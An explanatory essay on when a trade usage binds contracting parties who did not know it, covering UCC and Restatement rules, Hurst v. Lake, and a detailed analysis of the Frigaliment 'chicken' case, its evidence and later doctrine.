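# Binding outsiders to a trade usage they did not know

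## What a trade usage is and how a person can be outside it

People in a trade give some ordinary words their own meanings, and a contract dispute can depend on one such word. Suppose a lease of restaurant premises requires the landlord to pay for electricity and the tenant to pay for "gas or fuel used in the preparation of food." The tenant cooks with electricity, and the two disagree about who pays for it. In ordinary English electricity is not a fuel, so the landlord pays. But if restaurant owners in that town count cooking electricity as fuel, the tenant may have to pay. The example comes from a passage of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts reprinted in Open Casebook's *Contract Law*. The Restatement is a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It is not legislation, but American judges cite it often and adopt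 many of its rules.

Lawyers call a practice of this kind a trade usage. The doctrine lets a judge read a contract the way people in the business would read it. This suits them, but it is awkward for anyone who signs without knowing how they use words. American, English, Australian and international law do not all have the same rule for when a usage binds such a person.

### Words as a reasonable listener takes them

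Ignorance of a usage is not automatically a defence, because contract law gives little weight to what a person privately meant. In Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), a Virginia case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Assent*, A. H. Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant guest check that he and his wife would sell their farm to W. O. Lucy for $50,000. Both men had been drinking, and Zehmer later testified that he was bluffing and had whispered this to his wife out of Lucy's hearing. The judges doubted the story but held that it would make no difference if it were true. Lucy had good reason to take the paper seriously, so the Zehmers had to sell. The court judged a person's intention by what a reasonable observer would understand from their words.

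The same approach applies to vocabulary. According to a comment on section 200 of the Restatement, included in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, a person's words do not necessarily mean what that person expected them to mean, but a meaning binds someone only if that person had reason to know of it.

The principle does not specify which trade, if any, the reasonable listener works in. The Oregon Supreme Court (1932) noted in Hurst v. Lake that a bricklayer paid "$5.25 a thousand" earns that sum by building a wall of a certain size, even if it takes fewer than a thousand bricks. A reasonable bricklayer and a reasonable householder would understand the phrase differently, and neither would be mistaken. The court drew on the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who distinguished four senses of a word: its common sense in the community, its sense in a locality or among a body of traders, a sense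 the two parties share, and a sense only one party holds. Judges generally disregard the last of these, as they did in Zehmer's case. Disputes about trade usage are mostly over whether the community's sense or the traders' sense should govern.

### The definition

The standard American definition of a trade usage is in section 1-303(c) of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the model statute behind American sales law, which each state enacts for itself. The New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), which gives New York's text, defines a trade usage as any practice or method of dealing with "such regularity of observance in a place, vocation, or trade" that people are justified in expecting it to apply to the deal in question.

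A trade usage is a practice that other people follow regularly, so it can bind a complete stranger. The two parties need not have dealt with each other before. The UCC has a separate term, "course of dealing", for habits that develop between the same two parties.

A trade usage does not have to be old. English judges once required a custom to be ancient and universal, but the drafters of the UCC dropped both tests. Their official comments on an earlier version of the section, which appear in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, allow for new usages and for those that "the great majority of decent dealers" observe, even if some dealers dissent. The drafters also shifted the burden on fairness, so that commercial acceptance is enough to make a usage look reasonable at first sight, though judges may still refuse to enforce an unconscionable or dishonest one. Recognizing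 new usages suits a trade whose methods change, but it also means that a usage may bind an outsider before word of it has had much time to spread.

A party who relies on a usage must prove its existence and scope as facts, usually with witnesses. Some scholars doubt that many of the usages alleged in court exist. In *Custom in the Courts*, the law professor Lisa Bernstein (2015) studied UCC sales cases from 1970 to 2007 and found none in which a party offered figures to show that people regularly observed the practice. The contract's express terms prevail over a usage if the two cannot reasonably be read as consistent. The UCC also requires a party to give the other side fair notice before offering evidence of a usage. This prevents surprise at trial, but the notice comes long after the person who misread the contract signed it.

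### Giving a word a meaning, and adding a term

Under the UCC, a trade usage can give a particular meaning to words in the contract, as with "fuel" in the lease. It can also supplement or qualify the agreement by adding something the parties never wrote down.

Nanakuli Paving v. Shell Oil, a 1981 federal appeal, is an example of a usage that added a term. The contract set the price of asphalt at Shell's posted price on delivery. The paving company argued that suppliers in Hawaii gave "price protection", meaning that they held the old price for work a paver had already committed to. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's case notes, the judges held that such a usage could reasonably be consistent with the written price. No word in the posted-price clause could be read as an exception for such work, so the exception came entirely from the practice around the contract.

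An added term is usually a worse surprise for an outsider than a word with a specialist meaning, because the outsider can at least see the word. The restaurant tenant knows that the lease deals with fuel, and a careful tenant could ask what the word covers, but would have no reason to ask about a term that isn't written down. American law does hold customers to printed terms they never read, under section 211 of the Restatement, but those customers could have read them.

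The contrast is one of degree. Some words with specialist meanings, such as "thousand", are so ordinary that nobody would think to query them. A person who reads a familiar word and finds that it makes sense has no more warning of its specialist meaning than a person who has read nothing.

In the cases Bernstein classified, the parties used a trade usage to interpret the contract's words in 38.5 per cent and to fill a gap in the writing in 9.9 per cent. The second figure probably understates how often a usage adds to a contract, because Bernstein counted warranty disputes separately, at 16.5 per cent, and under the UCC a trade usage can create a warranty that the contract does not mention.

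### Where a judge starts

Under section 202(3) of the Restatement, a word that has a generally prevailing meaning takes that meaning, and a technical term takes its technical meaning when the parties use it in a transaction within its technical field. Neither rule applies if the parties showed a different intention.

The drafters illustrate the ordinary meaning with a fire insurance policy on lumber stored in "sheds". Without some sign to the contrary, the policy does not cover lumber in the basement of a two-story warehouse. They reason that Americans use English far more often in a sense the whole country would understand than in a sense peculiar to some group. So the ordinary meaning is a sensible first guess, but a party can offer evidence to displace it without first showing that the word is ambiguous.

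The drafters use the restaurant example again to illustrate the specialist meaning. If the local restaurant trade counts cooking electricity as fuel, a judge may read the lease that way. But suppose the lease also requires a tenant who installs a new electric range to put in a special meter and pay for the electricity the range uses. That clause would be pointless if the tenant were already paying for all cooking electricity, so it shows that the parties did not adopt the local usage. The drafters also caution that people often misuse technical terms, and a party may show that a technical word had a non-technical sense in the deal.

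In this example, the usage makes the tenant, who is in the restaurant business, pay the landlord, who is an outsider to it. Few people would find it unfair to hold the tenant to the vocabulary of its own trade. The case would be much harder if the tenant invoked the usage against a landlord who had never heard of it. Section 202(3) does not resolve that case, because its rule on technical terms depends on the field of the transaction, and a contract between an insider and an outsider may or may not fall "within" the insider's field.

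The remaining illustration, "minimum 50% protein", avoids that difficulty because both parties are in the trade and know the usage. It follows the facts of Hurst v. Lake. In March 1930 Roscoe Hurst agreed to sell the W.J. Lake company 350 tons of horse meat scraps at $50 a ton, with a discount of $5 a ton for any that tested below 50 per cent protein. Lake took the discount on one batch of 140 tons, which tested between 49.53 and 49.96 per cent. Hurst sued for the $700, arguing that dealers in horse meat scraps treat anything from 49.5 per cent up as 50.

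The trial judge ruled for Lake without hearing evidence, and the Oregon Supreme Court reversed. Some earlier courts had refused to hear evidence of usage when a contract was clear on its face, partly for simplicity and partly for fear of perjured testimony about invented customs. The Oregon majority found those reasons too weak to justify ignoring what the parties had meant. Lake also argued that the parties had rejected any rounding by writing an exact figure. The majority replied that on this logic "every trade term would deny its own meaning", and that dealers who want the literal sense can say so in the contract. The chief justice dissented. After a trial the case returned as *Hurst v. W.J. Lake*, and the court affirmed a judgment for the seller.

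At the first appeal, the judges had to assume that Lake knew about the rounding when it signed. Their decision is good authority that a usage can override even a number, but much weaker authority against a buyer who had never heard of the practice.

### Knowing, having reason to know, and being someone who should know

A person has actual knowledge of a usage if they are aware of it when they make the contract. The UCC's general definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Notice; Knowledge* (2014), use "knowledge" only in this sense.

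Reason to know is broader than actual knowledge. A person has reason to know of a usage if a reasonable person with the same information would infer that it exists or probably exists. Joyner v. Adams, a 1987 North Carolina appeal in Open Casebook's collection, illustrates the kind of evidence that can matter. A developer, J. R. Adams, had to develop all of Marguerite Joyner's land by a certain date or owe more rent. The last lot had pipes in place but no building. Adams showed that in the local property market a lot counts as "developed" once it has water and sewer lines and is ready for construction. Joyner had meant that construction should at least have begun. She testified that she had told Adams she wanted a more specific provision about buildings, which might have alerted him to her meaning. Her husband's experience in real estate might also have alerted the Joyners to what Adams meant.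 The appeal judges sent the case back because the trial judge had never decided what either side knew or had reason to know.

The chance that a usage exists need not be better than even. As O'Gorman (2014), in *Contract Law and the Hand Formula*, points out, under the Restatement a person can have reason to know of a fact that is less than 50 per cent likely, provided the chance is substantial. The Restatement contains little guidance on what "substantial" means. O'Gorman proposes to borrow a test from accident law, the Hand formula, under which a person is careless for skipping a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size:

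$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm and $L$ the loss. Suppose a buyer in Lake's position does not know about the rounding. If a telephone call to ask about "minimum 50%" costs $10 of the buyer's time and $700 depends on the answer, the call is worth making once the chance of a specialist meaning passes about 1.4 per cent. That is a severe standard, and the calculation understates the burden it puts on an outsider. An outsider does not know in advance which word has a specialist meaning, so they would have to ask about every word in the contract, which costs much more than one call.

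"Should know" goes further than "reason to know" because it implies a duty to others to find out the facts (Restatement, section 19, comment b). A landlord who has never heard a restaurant owner use the word "fuel" may have no reason to know its local meaning, but might still be someone who should know it if the law expects people who let restaurants to make inquiries. The distinction matters most for outsiders who had nothing to alert them to the usage.

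One employee of a company may know what another does not. Under the UCC, a firm has knowledge for the purposes of a deal once the information reaches the person handling that deal, or once it would have reached that person if the firm had kept up reasonable routines for passing on important information. A firm may therefore be treated as knowing something that the purchasing clerk who handled the deal did not.

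### Who is likely not to know

The newcomer has just entered the trade and has not yet learned its usages. Strictly speaking, this person is an insider, like the seller in *Frigaliment*, the 1960 chicken case, who was new to the poultry business. That status is a disadvantage. According to the *Sales and Leases Outline*, UCC section 1-303(d) binds people to a usage of their own trade even if they do not know of it, but to a usage of another trade only if they know or should know of it.

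A customer, such as a householder who hires a bricklayer, is outside the trade and may deal with it only once. Such a customer has little chance to learn the trade's vocabulary and little use for it afterwards.

Suppliers from a second trade are harder to classify as insiders or outsiders. They are experienced business people with usages of their own, and they may sell to the same industry for years, as Shell did with the pavers. Their experience can also mislead them. A "ram" is an animal to a sheep farmer and may be a hydraulic device to an engineer, and either might sign a contract for one without suspecting that the word had another meaning.

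The foreigner may know the trade thoroughly, but in another country. Since the UCC's definition covers usages of a place as well as of a trade, a practice can be confined to one country, and a merchant with thirty years in the business elsewhere may not know it. Long experience probably makes the mistake more likely, because the merchant sees no reason to ask about a word he has used for decades. The place can be as small as a town, so a restaurant owner who moves to the next town, where "fuel" includes electricity, is in much the same position.

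## The chicken case

*Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp.* (1960) is the best-known American case about a newcomer and a trade usage. In 1957 B.N.S., a New York company, sold frozen chicken to Frigaliment, a Swiss company. Frigaliment expected young birds for broiling and frying, but the larger birds it received were older stewing chickens. It sued, arguing among other things that "chicken" meant young chicken in the poultry trade. Judge Henry Friendly dismissed the claim. He normally heard appeals, but he tried this case without a jury, so his opinion covers the evidence as well as the law.

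### Two contracts and a conversation

Both contracts are dated May 2, 1957. The first required B.N.S. to supply 75,000 pounds of birds weighing 2½ to 3 pounds each, at $33 per hundred pounds, and 25,000 pounds of birds weighing 1½ to 2 pounds, at $36.50. The second was for 50,000 pounds of the heavier birds at the same price and 25,000 pounds of the lighter ones at $37. The parties described the goods as "US Fresh Frozen Chicken, Grade A, Government Inspected, Eviscerated", which did not specify the birds' age.

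The deal came about through an intermediary named Stovicek, who was attending the World Trade Fair in New York on behalf of the Czechoslovak government. He met Ernest Bauer, the secretary of B.N.S., there and telephoned a few days later to ask whether the company would export poultry to Switzerland. He then showed Bauer a cable of April 26 in which Frigaliment offered to buy 25,000 pounds of the heavier birds at up to 33 cents a pound, with an answer due the next morning. Bauer checked market prices and accepted. The rest of the order came through further cables.

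Frigaliment wrote these cables mostly in German but used the English word "chicken". The German word *Huhn* covers both *Brathuhn*, a broiler, and *Suppenhuhn*, a stewing chicken. Frigaliment said it had avoided *Huhn* because it understood "chicken" to mean only the young bird, and that the officers of B.N.S., who knew German well, should have realized this. But a Swiss buyer might also use an English word simply because the goods were American.

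Bauer's testimony weakened the argument more. He said he asked Stovicek what kind of chickens Frigaliment wanted, and Stovicek answered "any kind of chickens". Bauer said he then asked in German whether the cable meant *Huhn*, and Stovicek said yes.

Much therefore rested on one company officer's account of a private conversation. Frigaliment claimed that Bauer had told a different story in his deposition in March 1959, when Stovicek could still have contradicted him. Friendly said this would have been persuasive if true, but after reading the deposition he was not convinced that the two accounts conflicted. Frigaliment also argued that Stovicek had no authority to interpret its cable. Friendly accepted that Stovicek might have had no power to change the price or delivery dates. But Frigaliment was relying on the cable to show what the contract meant, so it could not reject the reading given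 by the man it had entrusted with the cable.

On May 28 Frigaliment found that the heavier birds in the first shipment were stewing chickens, and it complained by cable the same day. Many of the cartons and bags were plainly labeled as such. B.N.S. rejected the complaint, said it had 50,000 pounds of "chicken" and 25,000 pounds of "broilers" ready under the second contract, and asked whether to ship them. Frigaliment told it to ship, because it had already resold the goods, but insisted on "chickens" and said it would hold B.N.S. responsible for the costs. B.N.S. sent more stewing birds on May 29 and later stopped them at Rotterdam.

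B.N.S. argued that a buyer who thought it was owed young birds would have refused the second shipment after reading a cable that distinguished "chicken" from "broilers". It also pointed out that Frigaliment had delivered some of the larger birds to European customers as "poulets", and suggested that Frigaliment had thought of the narrow meaning only when those customers complained. Friendly gave neither point much weight in deciding what "chicken" meant, because Frigaliment had protested at once and kept protesting.

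### What Frigaliment had to prove about the usage

Apart from the cables, Frigaliment relied on a trade usage under which "chicken" meant young chicken. B.N.S. answered that it was new to the poultry trade in 1957. Friendly therefore required Frigaliment to prove more, following the principle in Wigmore's treatise on evidence that a trade's standard binds an outsider only if the outsider accepted it. Frigaliment could prove acceptance by showing that B.N.S. actually knew of the usage, or that the usage was so generally known that a judge could infer that B.N.S. knew of it.

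Frigaliment had no evidence of actual knowledge, and Friendly thought it quite plain that B.N.S. believed the opposite. Frigaliment therefore had to rely on general knowledge, for which Friendly applied the New York test from Walls v. Bailey (1872). Under that test, a usage must be so long-standing, well established, "notorious" and universal that a judge strongly presumes the parties had it in mind. "Notorious" here means so well known that anyone making such a contract is presumed to accept the usage. This is much harder to prove than a majority practice. If a third of poultry dealers had used "chicken" for older birds too, Frigaliment would probably have failed the test even though most dealers agreed with it.

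Wigmore was writing about people outside a trade, but B.N.S. had just entered one. Friendly treated this newcomer as an outsider without explaining why. This matters because a newcomer who counts as an insider usually cannot rely on ignorance of a usage.

### The witnesses

Frigaliment's most promising witness was Strasser, who bought goods in New York for a large chain of Swiss cooperatives. He testified that "on chicken I would definitely understand a broiler". He was in almost the same business as Frigaliment, so his understanding should have carried weight. But in his own orders he wrote "broiler" when he wanted young birds and "fowl" when he wanted older ones.

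Friendly thought this weakened the testimony considerably. He cited a 1761 remark by the English judge Lord Mansfield, which suggests that judges should give no credit to witnesses who assert a usage but cannot produce instances of it. Wigmore considered that too strict, and Friendly took the middle position that a witness's testimony about a usage loses much of its force if he consistently avoids relying on that usage himself. This seems right. Strasser's orders show that he preferred not to rely on the word "chicken" alone when money was at stake, but they do not prove that the usage was imaginary, since careful people often spell out things that their colleagues would have understood anyway.

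Niesielowski, an officer of a company that supplied the stewing birds to B.N.S., testified that "chicken" could mean a broiler, a fryer or a roaster but not a stewing chicken. But when B.N.S. inquired about "chickens", he had asked whether it wanted "fowl or frying chickens" and then supplied fowl. A day or two after Frigaliment accepted the contracts, he asked B.N.S. to change its order confirmation from "chickens" to "stewing chickens".

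The question about fowl suggests that the word was unclear on its own. The request for a correction helps Frigaliment more, because it suggests that a dealer saw "chickens" as a doubtful label for stewing birds. It also means that someone in the trade had told B.N.S. there was a distinction. Friendly does not say whether Niesielowski asked his question before B.N.S. accepted the Swiss offer. If he did, B.N.S. knew slightly more about the word than its plea of inexperience implies, though Bauer could reply that he had put the same question to Stovicek.

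The third witness for Frigaliment, Dates, worked for Urner-Barry, the publisher of a daily market report on poultry. He testified that "chicken" meant "broilers and fryers" in the trade. Frigaliment supported his testimony with price quotations published by Urner-Barry, the *Journal of Commerce* and Weinberg Bros., a large Chicago supplier, which all distinguished "chicken" from "fowl" in one way or another. Bauer admitted that "fowl" included stewing chickens. Friendly said this material would have been impressive if there had been no evidence against it.

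B.N.S. had evidence against the alleged trade usage. Weininger, who ran a chicken eviscerating plant in New Jersey, testified that "Chicken is everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey." Another witness, Fox, said the trade used the word for all the classes of bird. Sadina, who ran a food inspection service, said he would call any bird a chicken if it fell within the Department of Agriculture's classes of chicken. B.N.S.'s documents included government purchasing specifications that listed fowl under "chickens", and statistics from the Institute of American Poultry Industries that divided "Total chickens" into "Young chickens" and "Mature chickens".

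The witnesses disagreed about what "chicken" meant, but they agreed much more about how dealers behaved. Weininger said that a person who says "chicken" still has to specify the category. Strasser specified it in his orders, and Niesielowski asked for it. The Department of Agriculture's price reports never used "chicken" without further description. If the poultry trade had a regular practice in 1957, it was probably to name the kind of bird whenever the kind mattered. On that view, Frigaliment had a more basic problem than B.N.S.'s inexperience, because even a seller with thirty years in the trade would not have known from "chicken" alone which bird to send.

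The contracts required disputes to go to arbitration at the New York Produce Exchange, but neither company used that clause, and Friendly treated them as having waived it. Arbitrators from the exchange would presumably have known how dealers used the word, while Friendly had to learn it from six witnesses who disagreed.

### The prices

B.N.S. also argued that Frigaliment could not have expected broilers at the price it offered. In late April 1957 broilers of 2½ to 3 pounds cost between 35 and 37 cents a pound. B.N.S. bought fowl of that size at 30 cents. The two contracts covered 125,000 pounds of the heavier birds at 33 cents, so B.N.S. would receive $41,250 for them. Before other expenses, its position would have been as follows.

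| Birds supplied | Cost per pound | Cost of 125,000 pounds | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl | 30 cents | $37,500 | $3,750 profit |
| Broilers, lowest price | 35 cents | $43,750 | $2,500 loss |
| Broilers, highest price | 37 cents | $46,250 | $5,000 loss |

Frigaliment replied that 33 cents was closer to the 35-cent price of broilers than to the 30-cent price of fowl. It was closer by one cent, but that doesn't help Frigaliment, because a seller needs to buy for less than the sale price and only fowl were available for less than 33 cents. Friendly observed that Frigaliment must have expected B.N.S. to make some profit and could not have expected it to take a loss deliberately.

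B.N.S. seems unlikely to have planned to make up a loss on the larger birds with its profit on the smaller ones. The contracts covered 50,000 pounds of smaller birds, which everyone agreed were young. To cover a loss of $2,500 to $5,000, B.N.S. would have needed a margin of 5 to 10 cents a pound on them. They sold for about 37 cents, so it would have had to buy them for 32 cents or less. Friendly gives no market price for birds of that size, but larger broilers cost at least 35 cents at the time.

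The price argument is weaker on what Frigaliment knew. B.N.S. argued that Frigaliment must have looked into the American market, because it had reserved shipping space on April 23, three days before its cable, and that Stovicek, at least, should have known the prices. Friendly found this useful but not conclusive. At the end of his opinion he allowed that the market prices might not have been "sufficiently brought home" to Frigaliment. A Swiss company that did not know the New York price of broilers could have offered 33 cents for them in good faith.

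Frigaliment also argued from the two sizes in the contracts. Older birds do not come in the 1½ to 2 pound size, so the smaller birds had to be young, and Frigaliment inferred that "chicken" must mean young birds in the larger size too. Friendly answered that a seller could fill a contract for "apples" of two sizes with different kinds of apple. The comparison assumes that "chicken" can be a general word like "apple", which was the point in dispute, but it is enough to show that the two sizes are consistent with either meaning.

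### The government's definition and the burden of proof

The description in the contracts included the words "Grade A, Government Inspected". The Department of Agriculture's regulations on grading and inspecting poultry listed six classes of chickens: broiler or fryer; roaster; capon; stag; hen, stewing chicken or fowl; and cock or old rooster. B.N.S. argued that the parties had brought this list into their contracts by referring to government grading.

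Frigaliment replied that the reference covered only the grade and the inspection, and that the trade ignored the department's definition in any case. Weininger and Sadina contradicted the second claim. On the first, Friendly saw force in the view that the parties had made the regulations their dictionary, particularly since Frigaliment had asked for government grading in its first cable. But he described the contracts as making "at least oblique reference" to the regulations, which falls short of a finding that the parties had adopted the definition. That would have been a lot to infer from a reference to grading. The department's own buyers do not rely on the general word. A USDA purchase specification lists "ready-to-cook chickens" and then adds the class, broiler/fryers.

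Friendly had respectable evidence for both meanings, so the result depended on the burden of proof. Because Frigaliment was suing for breach of a warranty that the goods would match their description, it had to show that the parties had used "chicken" in the narrow sense, and it had not done so.

Friendly thought B.N.S.'s sincere belief that stewing birds would do counted only if it matched a meaning the words could objectively bear. It did, since it agreed with a dictionary sense of "chicken," the government's definition, some of the trade's usage, the market prices and what Stovicek had said. Friendly found it unnecessary to decide what Frigaliment had meant.

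If B.N.S. had sued instead, for example for the price of birds that Frigaliment had refused to accept, it might have had the burden of proving that stewing birds satisfied the contract. It had the better evidence, so it might have succeeded, but Friendly's decision does not establish that it would have.

The foreign buyer, Frigaliment, relied on the trade jargon, and the American seller pleaded ignorance of it. People often reverse these roles and remember a foreign buyer caught out by American jargon. That would make the case authority for excusing a foreigner from a local usage, which Friendly did not do. He decided only that Frigaliment had failed to prove the narrower meaning of "chicken". People often misremember this as a ruling that "chicken" means any chicken, which would wrongly make the case authority for preferring a word's ordinary meaning over a specialist meaning that the trade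 had clearly established.

### Friendly's second thoughts

Six months later, in an appeal about army surplus, Friendly suggested that he might have given the wrong reason for his earlier decision. The government had advertised several lots of cargo nets as Manila rope, and Dadourian Export bid $30,893 without inspecting them. At least some of the nets were made of cheaper fibre. In *Dadourian Export Corporation v. United States*, Judge Medina (1961) held for the majority that Dadourian could not get out of the purchase, because the terms of sale disclaimed any warranty of description and urged bidders to inspect the goods first.

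Medina relied on an earlier case about a surplus sale, United States v. Silverton (1952), in which a dealer had bought army "Webbing, scrap, mixed". The dealer said the trade used this to mean webbing without metal parts, but the shipment included canteen covers, cartridge belts and gas masks, mostly with metal attached. The court held that the trade meaning was irrelevant. The government had written its terms so that its salvage officers would not have to match their descriptions to usages they might never have heard of. An outsider who sells on terms like these does not need to plead ignorance of a usage, because the contract puts the risk on the buyer.

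Friendly dissented in *Dadourian* because he thought the buyer should be able to cancel. The government had offered three groups of nets and described only one as Manila, and it conceded that Manila was worth far more than other fibre. As one of his reasons, Friendly asked whether the two sides had ever agreed, since the government meant to sell the nets whether or not they were Manila and Dadourian meant to buy them only if they were. The parties may have been like those in *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), where a buyer and a seller of cotton had different ships in mind, both named *Peerless*.

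In a footnote to this passage of his dissent, Friendly wrote that *Frigaliment* "might better have been placed on that ground", meaning that Frigaliment and B.N.S. had no contract because each had meant a different thing by "chicken". He added that Frigaliment would still have borne the loss because of the seller's "not unjustifiable change of position".

When a supposed contract turns out not to exist, each side normally gives back what it received. But a party has a defence, called change of position, if it has reasonably acted on the deal in a way that would make reversing it unfair. B.N.S. had bought the birds, had them packed and sent them across the Atlantic, and Friendly suggested that B.N.S. should not have to pay for undoing all this. In *Dadourian*, by contrast, the mistake came to light before the buyer took the nets away, and the government could have cancelled the sale at little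 cost beyond advertising them again. Friendly made that point when he asked what reason there was to hold the buyer.

Friendly did not withdraw the judgment in the footnote. He began it with "It may be", and he would have left the loss where it was. The two explanations lead to different results only if the seller also has a claim. B.N.S. could have recovered damages for a refusal to take stewing birds if the parties had a contract that those birds satisfied, but not if they had no contract.

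The Restatement uses the same facts in an illustration to section 201, which deals with parties who attach different meanings to their words. A seller tenders stewing chicken under a contract for eviscerated "chicken", the buyer rejects it because it wanted broilers or fryers, and each claims damages from the other. Both act in good faith, each attaches a reasonable meaning to "chicken", and neither has reason to know of the other's meaning. Both claims fail because this is a mutual misunderstanding about an important term.

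The illustration assumes that neither company had reason to know what the other meant, which would have been the hardest fact to decide in the case itself. Friendly made no such finding. Under section 201, which Open Casebook reprints, a party's meaning prevails if that party had no reason to know of a different one and the other party had reason to know the first party's meaning. B.N.S. could fairly argue that it meets this test, because Bauer had asked what kind of bird the buyer wanted and the buyer's intermediary had told him that any kind would do. Frigaliment could point to the market reports and to Niesielowski's question, but a seller who asks and gets a clear answer has less reason to suspect a misunderstanding than a buyer who sends an intermediary with a single unexplained word. If that is right, section 201 would favour the seller's meaning, and the case would not be one of mutual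 misunderstanding.

Friendly's appeals court later adopted the no-contract solution in a dispute over a painting job. In *Flower City Painting Contractors, Inc. v. Gumina Construction Company*, Judge Gurfein (1979) held that a new painting firm and a builder had each reasonably understood the scope of the work differently, so there was no contract to enforce. He cited Friendly's footnote.

### The same sale today

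Friendly decided the case under New York's old sales law, before the UCC took effect there. The UCC would weaken the seller's plea of inexperience, because section 1-303(d) binds even newcomers to the usages of their own trade, whether or not they know them. B.N.S. had agreed to sell 175,000 pounds of poultry, so it is hard to argue that it was not in the poultry trade, however recently it had started.

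Frigaliment would also have less to prove about the usage. It would need to show only that the trade regularly observed it, not that every dealer followed it or that it was notorious.

But Frigaliment would still have to prove that dealers regularly used "chicken" for young birds only, and its evidence was poor. Three of its witnesses said dealers used the word that way, but two of them had acted as though they could not rely on that meaning. The seller's witnesses and several official documents supported the wider meaning. Frigaliment would come closer to winning under the UCC than it did in 1960, but it would probably still lose because it had not established the usage, and B.N.S.'s newness would hardly matter.

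In 1960 both sides assumed that New York law applied, and Friendly accepted this. Today a sale between a Swiss company and an American one would normally come under the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods. Switzerland and the United States have both joined this treaty, which applies to sales between businesses in different member countries unless the parties exclude it. Its usage rule depends on what is widely known in international trade, so evidence about dealers in New York and New Jersey might not be enough for Frigaliment.

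### Later studies of the word

The case interests linguists because "chicken" is ambiguous in an unusual way. In *Ambiguity and Misunderstanding in the Law*, Schane examines it alongside *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, where the name *Peerless* referred to two separate ships. But the two senses of "chicken" overlap, since every young chicken is also a chicken in the broad sense. Two people can therefore use the word differently for years without noticing, as long as the birds they discuss are young.

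It also makes it hard to tell whether the word is ambiguous or merely general. If it is general, a seller who promises chicken may deliver any kind, as a seller of apples may deliver any variety unless the buyer names one. If it is ambiguous, the seller has promised one of two things, and someone has to work out which. Friendly called the word ambiguous, but several of B.N.S.'s witnesses in effect described it as general.

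Corpus linguistics, the study of how people use words in large collections of text, is one way to investigate such questions. In a 2018 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Omri Ben-Shahar describes how Stephen Mouritsen applied it to an insurance policy that excluded injuries from "any sports". The insured person had been hurt while snorkeling. Mouritsen searched a large corpus of contemporary American English and examined the 100 most common contexts for "sport". At least 50 referred explicitly to competition under rules, and only one, about bungee jumping, referred unambiguously to recreation. He concluded that the ordinary meaning probably did not include snorkeling.

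The same method would need some care with "chicken". Young birds might well dominate any modern collection of recipes and menus because most people buy them, but that would not show that English speakers would refuse to call a stewing hen a chicken. The count for "sport" is open to a similar objection, since people may write about football far more than snorkeling and still regard both as sports.

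A general corpus would also be the wrong place to look for a specialist meaning. Ben-Shahar reports that Mouritsen's method can help identify cases where the parties probably intended a specialist meaning, but testing Frigaliment's claim would require texts from the poultry trade around 1957, such as orders, price lists and cables. Friendly had a small collection of such texts. The market reports mostly supported Frigaliment, the government and industry documents mostly supported B.N.S., and a larger collection might have shown which usage was typical.

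Some judges have more recently asked language models about ordinary meaning. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) discusses an insurance case in which Judge Kevin Newsom asked models "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?", and it argues that training on large amounts of text is not enough to prepare a model for such questions. *Generative Interpretation* (2023) is more optimistic about language models as a source of contractual meaning. Asking a model for the ordinary meaning of "chicken" would not have helped Friendly much, because dictionaries had already given him both senses. He needed to know which one poultry dealers used and whether B.N.S. had reason to know it. To help with that, a model would need the cables, the prices and Bauer's testimony, and that evidence would conflict just as it did for Friendly.

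## When a member of the trade can plead ignorance

A firm on its first big contract may know no more about a trade's usages than its customers do, but American law usually gives the customers more protection. The new poultry seller in *Frigaliment* did better than most newcomers because Judge Friendly applied a test from 1872, which the UCC has replaced for sales of goods. Judges have disagreed about how much of the older protection a newcomer still has.

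### Membership and awareness

Under section 1-303(d) of the UCC, in the text published by the New York State Senate, a usage can count if it belongs to the "vocation or trade in which they are engaged" or is one "of which they are or should be aware". "They" are the parties, so the first test most naturally covers a sale between two poultry dealers. A dealer's sale to a hospital kitchen would normally have to meet the second.

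A usage that qualifies in either way "may" explain the agreement or add to it, which leaves room for other evidence that these parties meant something else. The subsection ends with a rule that if part of the performance is to happen somewhere with its own usage, that usage may govern that part. This rule contains no reference to membership or awareness.

The *Sales and Leases Outline* treats membership in a trade and awareness of a usage as alternative grounds for binding a party to that usage. A poultry dealer who knows or should know of a poultry usage is already bound by awareness, so membership adds something only if it also binds a dealer who neither knows nor should know of the usage.

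There is also a practical reason to bind newcomers to the usage. A buyer can see that a company sells poultry, but often can't see how long it has done so or what its staff know. If newness were an excuse, the buyer would have to question every supplier about its history, and a supplier who regretted a deal could always testify that it had not known the usage. The newcomer knows that it is new, and it can recover what it spends on learning the vocabulary over its later contracts.

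Some judges nevertheless require more than membership in the trade. The Hawaii State Legislature's case notes to the earlier version of the section include a federal appeal decision that a usage binds a party only if the party had reason to know of it. That is hard to reconcile with the "or" in the text, unless the judges assume that anyone in a trade has reason to know its usages.

The UCC also leaves "engaged" undefined, and a trade can be wide or narrow. The official comments allow for usages that belong only to a special branch of a trade. A farmer who has grown potatoes for years may be new to selling them to chip factories, and someone has to decide whether these are one trade or two. A single purchase can't make a person a member of a trade, because then every customer would be one.

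A judge who wanted to excuse a newcomer could also rely on the UCC's definition of a usage. If the buyer knows that the seller has never made such a sale before, the seller could argue that the buyer was not justified in expecting the practice to apply to this transaction. The argument is reasonable but limited, because the definition is mainly about how regularly the trade follows the practice.

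### The Restatement's extra condition

The UCC's sales rules cover goods. For a painting job or a lease of land, judges look to general contract law and often to the Restatement, whose section 222 defines a usage of trade almost exactly as the UCC does. Ratterman's *Codification of Trade Custom and Usage as a Viable Supplement* quotes a version of section 222 in which the expectation that the usage will be observed must concern "a particular agreement" instead of "the transaction in question".

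Section 222(3) also adopts the UCC's two grounds for applying a usage. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a usage gives meaning to their agreement, or adds to it, if it belongs to the trade in which they are engaged or if they know or have reason to know of it. "Reason to know" replaces the more demanding "should be aware", but the change does not help a newcomer who counts as a member of the trade.

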